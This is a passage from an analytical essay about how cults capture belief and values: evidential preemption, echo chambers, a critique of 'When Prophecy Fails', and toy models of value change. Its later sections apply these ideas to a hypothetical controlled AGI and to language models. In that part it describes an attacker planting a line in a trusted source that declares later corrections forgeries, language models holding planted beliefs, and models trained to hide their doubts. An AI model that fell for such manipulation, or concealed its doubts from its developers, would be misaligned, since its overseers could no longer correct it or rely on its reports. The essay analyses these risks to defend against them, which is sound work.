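A group can also prepare its members for criticism before they hear any, which the philosopher Endre Begby calls "evidential preemption". *Against Evidential Preemption* (Butzer, 2024) gives its typical form as "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p". *Evidential Preemption* (2021), a notice from Begby's university, SFU, describes the method as undercutting opposing views without offering any additional argument or evidence.

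A speaker who mentions opponents in advance can lead even a reasonable listener to discount them. Begby (2021), in *Evidential Preemption*, starts from the general rule that someone who is justified in believing a speaker is also justified in assuming that the speaker has considered a large and representative sample of the evidence. If the speaker has mentioned the opponents, their disagreement seems to be part of that sample, so when the listener later meets one, the encounter appears to add nothing new.

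Honest people also warn others in advance about opposing claims. A doctor may warn a patient about false claims that a vaccine is dangerous, and the patient is right to be less alarmed when those claims turn up. The warning deserves this trust because the doctor has looked at the evidence, which the patient can partly check. A warning should lead people to discount new arguments less than the mere fact that somebody disagrees, because a speaker can foresee that critics will exist without having an answer to what they say.

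Some doctrines treat criticism as confirmation. "The world will hate us because we tell the truth", for example, is a prediction that criticism fulfils. By Bayes' rule, however, criticism should not change a member's belief if outsiders are equally likely to criticise the doctrine whether it is true or false.

Suppose, however, that an outsider who hears the doctrine has a 99 percent chance of criticising it if it is true and a 90 percent chance if it is false. Each criticism then multiplies the odds that the doctrine is true by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. Ten independent criticisms multiply them by about 2.6, so a member who starts at 50 percent belief and updates correctly on these probabilities ends at about 72 percent.

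The same numbers make the prediction dangerous for the group. The chance that an outsider hears the doctrine and does not criticise it is 1 percent if the doctrine is true and 10 percent if it is false, so each such outsider cuts a member's odds that it is true to a tenth. It would take about 24 criticisms to reverse that drop. If the doctrine is false and ten outsiders hear it, on average nine will criticise it and one will not, which lowers the member's confidence from 50 percent to about 19 percent. The group therefore benefits only if members count the critics and overlook everybody else. They probably will, because hostile articles circulate within a group, while indifferent outsiders write nothing for members to share.

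The calculation also assumes that the critics are independent, and it uses only the fact that somebody criticised the doctrine. If a critic produces bank records showing that the leader spent the donations on a yacht, the member has to ask how likely such records would be if the leader were honest. A general warning that the world will hate the group does not explain the records. The group can add that its enemies forge documents, but that excuse is a further assumption, which makes the group's whole account less probable.

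Such warnings make a closed community very different from one that simply hears little from outside. *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (Nguyen, 2018) uses "epistemic bubble" for a community that leaves out relevant voices, perhaps by accident. Someone who gets most of their news from like-minded friends may live in one. In an "echo chamber", members share beliefs that give them reasons to distrust everyone outside. Nguyen's main example is the audience of Rush Limbaugh, an American radio host. Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella found that Limbaugh attacked the mainstream media as a whole, answered opposing views while questioning the honesty of those who held them, and gave familiar words private meanings.

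More contact with outsiders can correct a belief held in a bubble but slightly strengthen one held in an echo chamber, which helps to explain why bubbles burst more easily. Suppose two members are each 90 percent sure of a doctrine, which means odds of 9 to 1. The member in a bubble has no reason to distrust outsiders and thinks criticism is five times as likely if the doctrine is false, so two independent critics lower that member's belief to about 26 percent. The member in an echo chamber multiplies the odds by 1.1 after each criticism, so the same two critics raise that member's belief to about 92 percent.

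Nguyen sees a striking parallel between echo chambers and the traditional account of cult indoctrination, though he notes that some scholars of religion and sociology reject that account. He also doesn't assume that members follow blindly, because someone raised in an echo chamber may follow good habits of reasoning and still move further from the truth.

### Treating doubt as a fault

In Evelyn Waugh's novel *Brideshead Revisited*, a priest asks a would-be Catholic what it would mean if the Pope predicted rain and none fell. The man suggests that it would be raining spiritually, but people would be too sinful to see it. Boudry quotes the passage as an example of shrinking what a prediction claims. The man's answer also blames the person who noticed the failure instead of the prediction.

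A healing group does the same if it tells patients who stay ill that they lacked faith. This explains every failure without calling the doctrine into question, and it is hard to check because hardly anyone can prove that their faith was strong enough. Members also have a reason to hide their doubts. If eight members of a group of twenty have doubts and none of them speaks, each of the eight sees nineteen apparent believers and may conclude that the problem is theirs alone. An honest show of hands would reveal the other doubters and could quickly change the group.

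Doubting oneself is often right. A pupil whose school experiment contradicts the law of gravity should suspect the stopwatch first. But many people have confirmed the law without relying on the teacher's word, and the school does not punish pupils who ask to repeat the measurement. A group that calls doubt a sin removes both safeguards.

A doctrine that absorbs contrary evidence works on people partly through guilt. A controlled AGI would feel no guilt, but its operators could tell it that its sensors or judgement were unreliable whenever it found something inconvenient, and it might believe them. If the people who rate a language model's answers dislike hearing doubts about some subject, training may teach the model to stop expressing them. Its developers would then lose a useful warning, whether or not the model's underlying view had changed.

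### The flood of December 1954

The most famous study of how believers respond to a failure is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials had sent her messages saying that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group by posing as believers.

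No saucers came, and in the early hours of 21 December Martin received a new message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity now telephoned reporters and tried to win converts. The psychologists concluded that committed believers who support one another may respond to a failed prophecy by recruiting, because every convert makes the belief feel more secure. Festinger presented the case again a year later in the book that launched the theory of cognitive dissonance.

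Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, compared *When Prophecy Fails* with magazines of the time and with Festinger's research notes, which an archive had recently unsealed. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) concludes that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it.

The group had been recruiting for months. In April 1954 Martin wrote down messages that told her to spread the news. Her follower Charles Laughead, a doctor, sent announcements to editors. The book states that apparently none of the more than fifty recipients of the first announcement printed it, but Kelly found it in the September issue of a magazine called *Roundhouse*. Before the flood was due, Festinger and Schachter recorded a "vigorous attempt to sell" the doctrine to five teenage boys. The book also treats similar events differently depending on their date. When Martin spent over an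 hour explaining the prophecy to a cemetery salesman in early December, the book counted it as part of a period of little recruiting. It counted a similar talk with an air force sergeant on 18 December as evidence of a recruiting drive.

The researchers also helped produce the behavior they had come to observe. Members called Riecken "Brother Henry" and regarded him as spiritually important. When the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Outside, he told Laughead that his faith was failing and asked for help. Laughead replied that he had given up just about everything and said, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back in and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Another observer, Liz Williams, had impressed members with an invented dream in which a luminous man saved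 her from a flood. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, a news report on the controversy, says the researchers and their observers made up a third of the membership.

The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a flying saucer magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. She went on teaching for decades under another name, but none of the 24 books of her teachings defends the prophecy or the message that followed it. Festinger gave inconsistent accounts of how strongly the members had believed. In 1956 he and his colleagues counted only eight heavily committed people among the 33 who attended meetings in Michigan, but in 1957 he described a group of 25 to 30 people who "believed completely".

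Kelly treats Martin's 1955 statement as a recantation. It looks just as much like a late weakening of the prediction, from a physical rescue to something less definite. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the failure. Kelly answers this kind of objection in the article by arguing that *When Prophecy Fails* made a claim about belief in one particular prophecy, and that this belief ended. Both descriptions fit Gershman's formula. The Laugheads had believed in alien contact before they met Martin, so they could abandon the flood prophecy without giving up that belief.

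Later studies of other groups also count against the book. A 1962 study reported that a Pentecostal group did not start seeking converts after its prediction of disaster failed, and a 1983 study reported that a Baha'i group became smaller, less convinced and less enthusiastic after a similar failure. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions reduced recruiting. Groups that survive are easier to find and study than groups that have vanished, which makes survival look more common than it is. Kelly (2023) argues in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* that even in the published cases, the most common outcome is the end of the group. An influential 1985 review had named five survivors, but Kelly found that two of them had broken up immediately, one had lost many members and the fate of another could not be verified.

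Groups that base a prophecy on a widely accepted authority such as the Bible fare better than those that rely on a leader's private revelations. When a prophecy fails, members of a Bible group can blame the interpretation and keep their faith in the Bible, while a prophet's followers have little to blame except the prophet.

A group can also look more convinced after a failure even though every member has become less sure. Suppose five members are 90 percent sure and five are 40 percent sure, an average of 65 percent. The prophecy fails, the five doubters leave, and the other five fall to 80 percent, which raises the group's average by 15 points. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer, called this sort of change "evaporative cooling" in an essay. A forum discussion, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, points out that the essay relied on Festinger's book. The mechanism doesn't require dissonance,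 so it could be real even though its best-known example is not.

The classic case now shows only that some members explained away a failure for a few days, with encouragement from a researcher they took for a spiritual guide. Gulyas thinks the flaws damage dissonance theory less than Kelly seems to think, and psychologists have also tested the theory in laboratories, including with the essay experiments that researchers later adapted for GPT-4o. But Dorothy Martin's followers are not good evidence that people believe more strongly after a failed prediction, so they give no good reason to expect the same of an AI system.

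### When a learner should reach the truth

Under fairly mild conditions, a learner that follows Bayes' rule will converge on the truth however wrong it was at first. In the simplest case, the learner considers a finite number of hypotheses, gives the true one a probability above zero, and keeps making independent observations whose frequencies the hypotheses predict differently. It must also know how those observations reached it. As the observations accumulate, the probability it gives the true hypothesis approaches 1.

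Even extreme confidence in a false doctrine does not last long when the evidence is unfiltered. The herbal remedy for migraine succeeds 70 percent of the time if the doctrine is true and 40 percent if it is false. A fanatic who starts with odds of a million to one in the doctrine's favour and sees 40 successes in 100 unfiltered trials should end with odds of about 200 to 1 against it.

The result fails for a learner that gives the truth a probability of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Few people would say they are certain of a doctrine, but a learner can have the same problem if it has never thought of the right explanation. Suppose a member considers only two possibilities, that the remedy works or that enemies have sabotaged it. A hundred failed trials will convince the member of sabotage, because the member never considered that the remedy might be worthless.

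If every observation is equally likely under two hypotheses, no number of observations will change the odds between them. Martin's message about the cancelled flood is an example, because a world that God has spared looks the same as a world that was never in danger. Observations can't refute such a doctrine, but they shouldn't make an honest learner more confident in it either.

Learners may also stop collecting evidence too soon. People and machines usually avoid what has gone badly before, which is sensible but means they seldom discover when they were wrong to avoid it. The organisation researchers Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one.

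The learning rule V ← V + α(r − V) easily produces the effect. Suppose a former member publishes a newsletter. Half of the issues are useful, with a reward of 1, and half are upsetting, with a reward of −0.6, so an issue is worth 0.2 on average and reading the newsletter is worthwhile. A reader starts with V = 0, learns quickly (α = 0.5), and opens the next issue only if V is at least 0. Half of all readers begin with an upsetting issue, which lowers V to −0.3, and they never open another. If the first issue is useful, V rises to 0.5, but an upsetting second issue lowers it to −0.05. Three quarters of readers have therefore stopped after two issues. Two upsetting issues in a row always push V below 0, so every reader eventually stops.

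A reader who thinks too highly of a group's magazine tends to correct the mistake, because they keep reading it and can be disappointed. If they underrate a source and stop reading it, their opinion stays too low because they see nothing new that could raise it. A group that wants to keep its members away from critics may therefore only need to make the first meeting unpleasant, and critics who shout at members or kidnap them do this for the group.

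### Which of these failures a machine would share

The hot stove effect should apply to any brain-like AGI, with or without social drives, because it would choose its thoughts and actions by their learned value. Suppose a controlled AGI gets one bad measurement from an outside laboratory and stops consulting it. If somebody later falsifies the results from the AGI's own laboratory, it will no longer be consulting the source that could have revealed this. A curiosity drive might lead it to check the outside laboratory again. Few human cult members would accept a rule that made them read their critics regularly, but an AGI's builders could make it consult a neglected source at random, say one time in twenty. This would take a little extra effort and would stop a bad first impression from becoming permanent.

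The same effect can occur when developers train language models with rewards, because training scores only the answers a model produces. If a model has almost stopped giving a certain kind of answer, training has little chance to reinforce it, even if it is good. After training, an agent that gets one useless result from a search tool may also ignore the tool for the rest of its session.

A language model is unlikely to give any claim a probability of exactly zero, because it gives every possible next word at least a tiny probability. The beliefs that Slocum and colleagues planted in their experiments resembled strong convictions more than absolute ones, since detailed contrary evidence could still weaken them. A brain-like AGI that learned its concepts from scratch might have a worse problem. If its teachers had never given it the idea that they could be mistaken, it would have to invent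 that idea before any evidence could support it.

Greater intelligence is of limited help with doctrines that fit every outcome, because even the best reasoner learns nothing from evidence that is equally likely whether the doctrine is true or false. A more intelligent reasoner may also be better at inventing excuses for the doctrine, and a language model can write a dozen plausible ones in seconds. But an AI system does have an advantage in keeping records. It can write down before an event what the doctrine rules out, estimate how much less probable each excuse makes the doctrine, and count the outsiders who were indifferent as well as those who objected. It may not do this unasked, and the record is useful only if the people who supply the doctrine cannot edit it.

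Discrediting critics in advance is harder to guard against, because developers need AI systems to heed some warnings about whom to distrust. They train language models to distrust instructions in web pages and emails, since attackers hide commands there that the models might otherwise obey. But a model that learns to trust some sources and discount others trusts in the same way as a member of an echo chamber, and its safety depends on the sources it trusts most. An attacker who gains access to one of those sources could add a line saying that any later correction is a forgery. Developers can limit the damage by giving the model a way to verify a correction independently of the source it corrects, such as a signature that only the developer can produce.

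## How changed beliefs become changed values

A false belief can change what an agent does without changing what it wants. Suppose somebody convinces a controlled AGI that another system has taken over its solar-cell project, so the AGI hands over its data. It still wants better solar cells, so it will go back to work if it learns the truth. If its values had changed, learning the truth would not bring it back to the project.

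In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Steven Byrnes describes brain-like AGI as having two separate learning processes that run side by side. One updates beliefs from what the learner senses, and the other updates desires from reward. For example, hearing that the capital of Uganda is Kampala gives someone a new belief without changing their desires, while trying a new activity and enjoying it gives them a new desire.

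Believing a doctrine can change a learner's values only if the doctrine connects to something the learner already values. In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes imagines a man who insists that trousers must have an even number of belt loops, because otherwise the number would be odd. Nobody cares, since nothing they value depends on it. If he said that a principle would bring justice to the oppressed, people would listen, because justice already appeals to them. A cult recruit who wants a loving family may likewise come to want whatever the group says will create one.

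### One plan, two descriptions

Byrnes suggests that the learned value of a thought is roughly an average of the values of its parts, weighted by how much attention the learner gives each part. (This is attention in the ordinary sense, not the mechanism in language models.) For example, going to the gym appeals to someone when they think of it as keeping a New Year's resolution, but repels them when they think of the noise and the cold.

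A toy example with invented numbers shows what a group could do with this. A member considers a plan that fits two descriptions. "Hurts a person" has a learned value of −1, and "serves the cause" has a learned value of +0.5. If a is the share of attention that goes to the cause, then

value of the plan = 0.5a − 1(1 − a) = 1.5a − 1

With equal attention, the plan scores −0.25 and the member rejects it. If the doctrine draws 80 percent of the member's attention to the cause, the plan scores +0.2 and the member accepts it. The score turns positive when the cause gets more than two thirds of the member's attention. The member still knows that the plan will hurt somebody, and both learned values and the reward function are unchanged.

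Loaded language is well suited to shifting attention. A phrase such as "restoring a brother's purity" mentions the cause and leaves out the beating. A group can also shift its members' attention while making them value the cause more. If its meetings raise that value from 0.5 to 1, giving the cause any more than half of one's attention is enough to favor the beating.

The example simplifies Byrnes's theory, which is itself uncertain. He holds that only the brain's estimate of a thought's value is roughly linear, and that innate drives can override the estimate. He uses this to explain why people enjoy imagining the defeat of an enemy they dislike thinking about. He rewrote this part of his account in June 2026 and says he may not have sorted out all the details.

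So far the group has secured one decision. When the meeting ends, the member's attention may return to an even split, and the plan would then score −0.25 again. For the change to last, the learned values must change.

Thinking about the harm and the cause together would not, alone, help the group much. Byrnes expects that when two thoughts keep following each other, their values drift closer together. With a learning speed of 0.1, one such exchange would raise "hurts a person" to −0.85 but lower "serves the cause" to +0.35. Even with 80 percent of attention on the cause, the plan's score would then fall from 0.2 to 0.11. The cause loses value about as fast as the harm comes to seem less bad, so a group has good reason to discourage its members from thinking about the two together.

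Rewarding the member after the act works better. Suppose the group praises the member each time, giving a reward of 1, and the act has no other reward or penalty. Under the learning rule from earlier sections, seven praised acts raise the value of hurting a person from −1 to just above 0. The member would then accept the plan even when thinking only of the harm. Learning that the leader is a fraud would remove one reason for the next act, but the member would still be in the habit of finding such acts acceptable.

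Members may change what they say about their values much earlier than this. Byrnes points out that when people state a value, they are thinking mainly about how the statement makes them look, to others and to themselves. A man can sincerely call himself a good friend and be a bad one. Similarly, a recruit may sincerely declare total devotion after a week and still refuse to hurt anybody. An AI system's statements about its values could be just as poor a guide to its conduct.

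### What pulls a value back

The seven praised acts changed the member's values so easily because the example left out the victim. Byrnes explains in *Social drives 1* (2025) that sympathy reward, the drive that makes other people's happiness rewarding, also makes their distress unpleasant. If the victim's distress contributes −1.5 to the member's reward, the total is −0.5 even with the praise. However often the member repeats the act, the value of hurting a person will settle near −0.5 and never become positive.

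This drive can also act before any harm occurs, because it responds to what a person imagines. Byrnes compares it to fear of spiders. Someone who sees a large spider and shuts their eyes does not feel safe, since they still believe the spider is there.

He illustrates the point with a story in which an all-powerful being offers him a series of bargains. On the first day, 100,000 people will be spared HIV if a distant alien gets a speck of dust in its eye. He accepts. The bargains get worse each day, and by the tenth the being asks him to destroy a planet of happy aliens so that his spouse can have a bubble tea. Nobody would ever find out, but he refuses, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is as real a penalty to him as a stubbed toe. Groups that raise their demands gradually depend on each step feeling much like the last, but a learner's sympathy makes the later steps feel worse.

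According to Byrnes, however, sympathy can fail for the same reasons that disapproval may not hurt, for example because a person ignores the sufferer or sees them as an enemy. Sympathy even gives people a motive to do this, since it makes another's suffering unpleasant and looking away is often easier than helping. A doctrine that calls the victims vermin, or says that pain is healing them, offers members relief from their distress at the suffering.

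Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever keep looking. He suggests that they like to see themselves as compassionate, that anxiety forces their attention back, and that love and an interest in other people contribute. This complicates his own plans for a social-instinct AGI, because he sees little use for love or a general drive to interact with people, yet by his account both help to keep sympathy active. An AGI with sympathy but without those drives might find it easier than a person does to look away.

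A controlled AGI may have no such signal. Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, disagrees. He argues that empathy arises naturally in systems that learn to predict reward, and did not need to evolve for its social benefits. A system that has learned to expect something bad when it is damaged might expect the same when it sees another system damaged. In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Byrnes answers that brains easily learn to feel differently about things that are partly alike, such as tofu and feta.

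The learning rule supports Byrnes's view here, at least for a system that keeps learning. Suppose a controlled AGI at first gives another's injury a value of −0.5 because it resembles an injury to itself. Each time the AGI sees such an injury and receives no penalty, the value moves a tenth of the way to 0. After 20 cases the value is about −0.06, because the initial empathy was a mistaken prediction that experience corrected.

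USC Dornsife reports an experiment in which participants came to care about someone after researchers linked that person's happiness to rewards, and kept caring after the rewards stopped. A group could use the same method to make recruits care about its leader. But the participants already had human social drives, which may have kept them caring once the rewards had drawn their attention to the other person. The experiment therefore cannot show that a system without those drives would keep caring.

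If the controlled AGI has no sympathy, only the effects on its task can deter it from harming people. It would lose reward by harming someone who supplies it with silicon, but not by harming someone whose absence makes no difference to its solar cells.

### Byrnes's two dilemmas

Builders could try to prevent this by fixing an AGI's values once they are good enough. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes describes two related dilemmas and explains why he finds it unacceptable either to fix the values or to let them keep changing.

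The "visceral reaction updating dilemma" arises when a system trains an AGI's immediate reactions by labeling things as good or bad, or honest or dishonest. If the training continues indefinitely, the labels will eventually train the wrong reactions. For example, human raters might label answers accurately today, but an AGI that invented new methods of persuasion could get deceptive answers labeled "honest". If the training stops, the AGI keeps learning about the world, and its old reactions gradually lose their intended meaning. It is unclear how useful a reaction against "deceiving a person" would be once the AGI deals with copies of people's minds or groups of people who share their thoughts.

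The broader "value drift dilemma" is whether to lock in an AGI's present values, such as its belief that torture is bad. If none are locked in, nobody can predict what the AGI will want after great changes in technology and understanding. Locking them in takes away its chance to grow morally, and the fixed values may fail in a world they do not fit.

Byrnes had already examined the drawbacks of locking in values in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, using an example close to the subject of cults. Suppose an AGI has a fixed desire for "corrigibility", meaning being a helpful assistant to people with whatever they are trying to do, and could talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. The ideas that make up corrigibility conflict over whether it should. A person would consider the case from several sides and notice how each made them feel. An AGI without human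 social drives could not consult those feelings, and Byrnes doubts that its answer would resemble ours. He adds that people tend to overlook this problem because, to them, words such as "helpfulness" and "flourishing" largely mean whatever seems good on reflection.

Fixing an AGI's values would give it only limited protection from capture. In the toy example, builders could freeze "hurts a person" at −1 so that no amount of praise would raise it. But a doctrine that drew 80 percent of the AGI's attention to the cause would still produce a score of +0.2 without changing any stored value. A doctrine could also persuade the AGI that its victims did not count as persons. Builders would therefore have to protect the AGI's attention and concepts as well as its values, but the AGI could hardly learn anything if its concepts were frozen.

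The human brain may use a compromise. Byrnes thinks it contains a learned detector for other people, which updates when somebody is physically present and otherwise keeps its settings. People therefore do not lose their compassion for absent friends just because hurting them has no visible consequences. The same arrangement can also preserve bad reactions. If the mere idea of a spider causes fear, the fear seems to confirm itself, and meeting thousands of harmless spiders may not remove it. Similarly, a cult member who has learned to feel disgust at outsiders could meet many pleasant ones without the disgust fading.

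Byrnes now leans towards the first option in both dilemmas, which is to let the training continue and leave most values open. He argues that humanity already lives this way, and that an AGI with foresight could act to preserve the values it considers important, as people do. Byrnes, for example, has never smoked because he does not want to become addicted. He also hopes to postpone the worst of the problem by having an early AGI think and give advice before anyone uses it to transform the world, though he concedes that philosophy alone could change its outlook greatly.

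The comparison with humanity is only partly reassuring. Human values drift in millions of people at once and in different directions, so one person's conversion seldom has much effect on humanity as a whole. A single very powerful AGI would have no peers to offset a change in its values. Foresight would help it avoid a recruiter it had recognised, much as Byrnes avoids cigarettes, but would do little to protect it from changes that looked like ordinary learning.

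An agent may find it hard to tell moral growth from capture, because both feel like seeing more clearly. Byrnes doubts that moral reflection has to lead everyone to the same conclusions. Once a person starts to like a way of thinking, such as trusting their gut or distrusting doubt, it changes their later judgments. One partial test is whether they keep the new value after encountering people and facts that were missing from their old surroundings. A person who gives up eating meat after hearing both sides passes this test more easily than one who heard only from activists, even if the activists were right.

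### Values from reward or from culture

All of this assumes that people acquire values mainly through reward. A commenter on Byrnes's essay proposes that much more of morality comes from culture, which people absorb as they learn to predict the world. Culture reflects more than social instincts, because cooperation can benefit selfish people too, and careful reasoning can extend a feeling far beyond its original objects. For example, hardly anyone before the 18th century felt what some utilitarians now feel about the suffering of distant strangers.

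Slavery is the reader's strongest evidence that sympathy can fail to correct people's values. For most of history, people lived beside slaves, saw them suffer every day and rarely objected. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects sympathy alone to keep an AGI with social instincts decent. It is less of a problem for Byrnes's theory, which allows sympathy to fail in several ways. For example, it would fail if people saw slaves as unimportant or as not quite people.

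Byrnes replies that people absorb culture because their innate drives make them want to. Some people regard bees as little machines until their friends start to care about bees, and then they care too. He also points out that people in every society learn that both kindness and cruelty are possible and still have to choose between them, so no society is kind merely because nobody has thought of being cruel.

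Sociopaths learn their culture's rules as well as anyone but often do not adopt its concern for others, which suggests that adopting values requires a social drive as well as learning. Language models are evidence against this, because they pick up moral judgements from human writing without any known social drive. But language models learn largely by imitation, while *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) attributes the competent behaviour of brains entirely to reinforcement learning, so a social drive may be necessary for systems that learn as brains do but not for those that learn by imitation.

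The disagreement matters most for a controlled AGI. If Byrnes is right, the AGI could read a cult's entire library and understand why members love the leader without coming to love him. But if absorbing a culture is enough to acquire its values, reading the library could be dangerous. The culture view also makes it riskier to fix an AGI's values early. An AGI that took its morality from the educated opinion of 1700 and could not revise it would still accept slavery.

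### How reward steers thought

A changed value can make it harder to give up the beliefs that changed it. This is motivated reasoning, which Byrnes explains in *Valence & Beliefs* without assuming that wanting something to be true is enough to make someone believe it. A man who wants to be rich doesn't open his wallet and see it full of cash, because he learns what is in it by looking.

But Byrnes's wishes do affect where he looks for evidence. He imagines wanting to believe that socialists are violent. He could search for news about violent socialists, read the top 50 stories and avoid thinking about what he was doing. His beliefs would then adjust to the evidence in the normal way. This is the control of information described earlier, except that the learner chooses what he sees.

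The same thing happens when people think without acting. Someone who wants to open a coconut imagines succeeding while thinking of ways to do it, and the appeal of success makes each step of the search more attractive. Someone looking for flaws in their own design has to keep imagining it failing, which makes each step unpleasant, so they tend to stop at the first excuse. A cult member trying to work out how the leader could be wrong faces the same difficulty, and it gets worse as the member comes to value the cause more.

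Worry is an exception. A parent whose child is late home imagines one disaster after another without wanting to. Byrnes believes that in such cases anxiety directly draws attention to the thoughts, however unappealing they are. An anxious cult member may therefore examine a doubt that a contented one would drop.

People reason well about whether they have packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong. They reason worse about politics, where their mistakes rarely harm them personally. Byrnes suggests making it less painful to be wrong and taking pride in checking. Groups that punish doubt and praise certainty do the opposite.

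He expects any practical AGI to have some of this weakness, because a system that can direct its own thinking towards useful questions can also direct it away from unwelcome ones. He also expects a sufficiently intelligent AGI to notice the problem and learn habits that correct it. A controlled AGI would learn these habits soonest when thinking about solar cells, where a wrong belief produces a bad cell. It would have much less reason to learn them when thinking about its owners' honesty.

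### Whether ability protects

A well-known experiment suggests that better reasoners are more biased, contrary to what one might expect. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested the numeracy of 1,111 American adults and then asked them to interpret a small table of results. Some saw results from a trial of a skin cream.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
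|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The data count against the cream, because 75 percent of the patients who used it improved, compared with 84 percent of those who did not. Someone who looks only at the largest number might conclude that the cream works. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table showing whether crime fell or rose in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the column headings for half of the participants, which reversed the right answer.

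Numerate people did better on the skin cream problem. On the handgun problem, numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited a person's politics. Less numerate people were 25 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics, and highly numerate people were 45 points more likely. Byrnes's theory can explain this pattern. People who like the obvious reading of the table have no reason to keep thinking, while those who dislike it look for a mistake, which numerate people are better at finding.

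Later studies have not supported the finding well. *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy* (Persson et al., 2021) did not find that the bias grew with numeracy. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample chosen to represent the American public. Prior knowledge can also look like motivation in this design, because someone who has read a good deal of evidence that handgun bans fail has an honest reason to recheck a table that seems to show the opposite.

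It is therefore doubtful that ability makes people more biased. But these studies do not show that ability protects people either, since numerate people were about as biased as everyone else. Reasoning ability helps people who are trying to find the truth, but does not by itself make them try. This is consistent with the behavior of language models with planted beliefs, which seldom gave up those beliefs when they had more time to reason. An AGI's intelligence would be poor evidence that it could not be captured, particularly on questions where it never learns that it was wrong.

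### Harm from conviction

At the extreme, these changes can lead people to harm others for a cause. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism by three features: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. The toy example suggests what each contributes. Certainty keeps attention on the cause, since a fanatic sees no point in considering objections. Hatred of the victims removes sympathy for them, or even makes their suffering pleasant. When a movement treats compassion as weakness and violence as a virtue, the harm itself gains a positive value.

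The essay counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, including the Holocaust, Stalin's and Mao's mass killings and the Taiping Rebellion. It attributes 69 percent of deaths from mass violence in that period, about 174 million, to fanatical actors and 16 percent to non-fanatical ones. These figures rest on the essay's own classifications, which it calls uncertain, and every case also had other causes, such as economic collapse or a struggle for power. Because the count includes only atrocities, it cannot show how many fanatical movements never killed anyone.

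Not everyone who took part was a fanatic. The essay describes many followers as ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty, and others as conformists or opportunists. Strong moral conviction does not by itself make someone a fanatic either. Martin Luther King held radical views for his time, but he stayed open to evidence, worked with people outside his own group and rejected violence.

Some wishes to harm are surprisingly common in the general population. In a survey of 1,084 people, researchers counted those who met three criteria. They had to agree that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people forever, choose "forever" in a separate question about how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and say that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved it. Between 11 and 14 percent of respondents met all three criteria in the United States, Britain and Pakistan,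 and between 19 and 25 percent did in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Answering a survey has no real consequences, and most of these people would presumably not torture anyone. But the results are a warning to builders who plan to copy human social drives without first removing the pleasure in an enemy's pain.

Fanatics are sure they are right, so they respond to the value drift dilemma by resisting further reflection and trying to make their present values permanent. An AGI that could lock in its values would be very useful to them, because it would keep serving the cause after human followers had grown tired or changed their minds. The essay argues that the worst futures may come from AI that faithfully obeys such people, which would not require anyone to capture the AI.

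The essay attributes every atrocity on the list mainly to fanaticism except the First World War and the Congo Free State, where King Leopold II of Belgium's agents killed and mutilated people chiefly for profit. The Congo is probably the better model for a controlled AGI. The people running Leopold's enterprise wanted rubber and gave very little weight to those who had to collect it. A system with no sympathy in its reward function could treat people the same way without hating them or believing in any cause.

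## Leaving, correction and copying

People who serve a cause often lose faith in it and leave. Rocky's *Why people leave cults*, an online forum post, reproduces the abstract of a study of 101 Spanish former members of abusive groups. Most left after personal reflection, without outside intervention, and gave their own disillusionment as the main reason. To become disillusioned, a member needs something to measure the group against, such as a broken promise or a better life elsewhere. An AI system may have little of this, but its developers can intervene in ways that a cult member's family cannot.

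### Reasons to leave and reasons to stay

Many people leave cults because of family and old friends. A controlled AGI would have neither, and a language model without stored memories doesn't remember users from earlier conversations. A social-instinct AGI might miss people it had worked with outside the group, but only if its builders had copied human drives such as loneliness and love.

Boredom also makes members more likely to leave a group. An AI system would not tire of selling flowers, but a brain-like AGI's curiosity drive would make a doctrine less rewarding once the AGI had nothing new to learn from it. If the builders weaken that drive once the AGI knows enough to be useful, they also remove one of its few reasons to look for other ideas.

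A recruit who leaves a cult can return to an earlier life, and a language model can fall back on the text it learned from before anyone tried to change it. An AGI trained on the doctrine from the start would have nothing to go back to. But failed promises can disappoint any learner that finds out about them.

A toy calculation shows how much the missing reasons for leaving matter. Suppose family, boredom and failed promises each lead 10 percent of the remaining members to leave every year, independently of one another. About 73 percent stay each year, and 4 percent are left after ten years. If only failed promises can make a system leave, it has a 35 percent chance of still serving the group after ten years, or 100 percent if somebody also hides the failures. The cult analogy therefore understates how long a group could keep hold of a system that has no social drives and whose evidence the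 group controls.

A controlled AGI also lacks a cult member's reasons to stay. CREST notes that over a "cult career", members come to have more to lose by leaving. Charles Laughead, for example, felt he had too much at stake to doubt. An AGI that has handed over its data has lost the data whether or not it stays, and nobody can threaten it with loneliness. The analogy therefore makes leaving seem harder than it is for the AGI, provided the evidence reaches it and only its beliefs have changed, not its values.

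### Deleting the conversation

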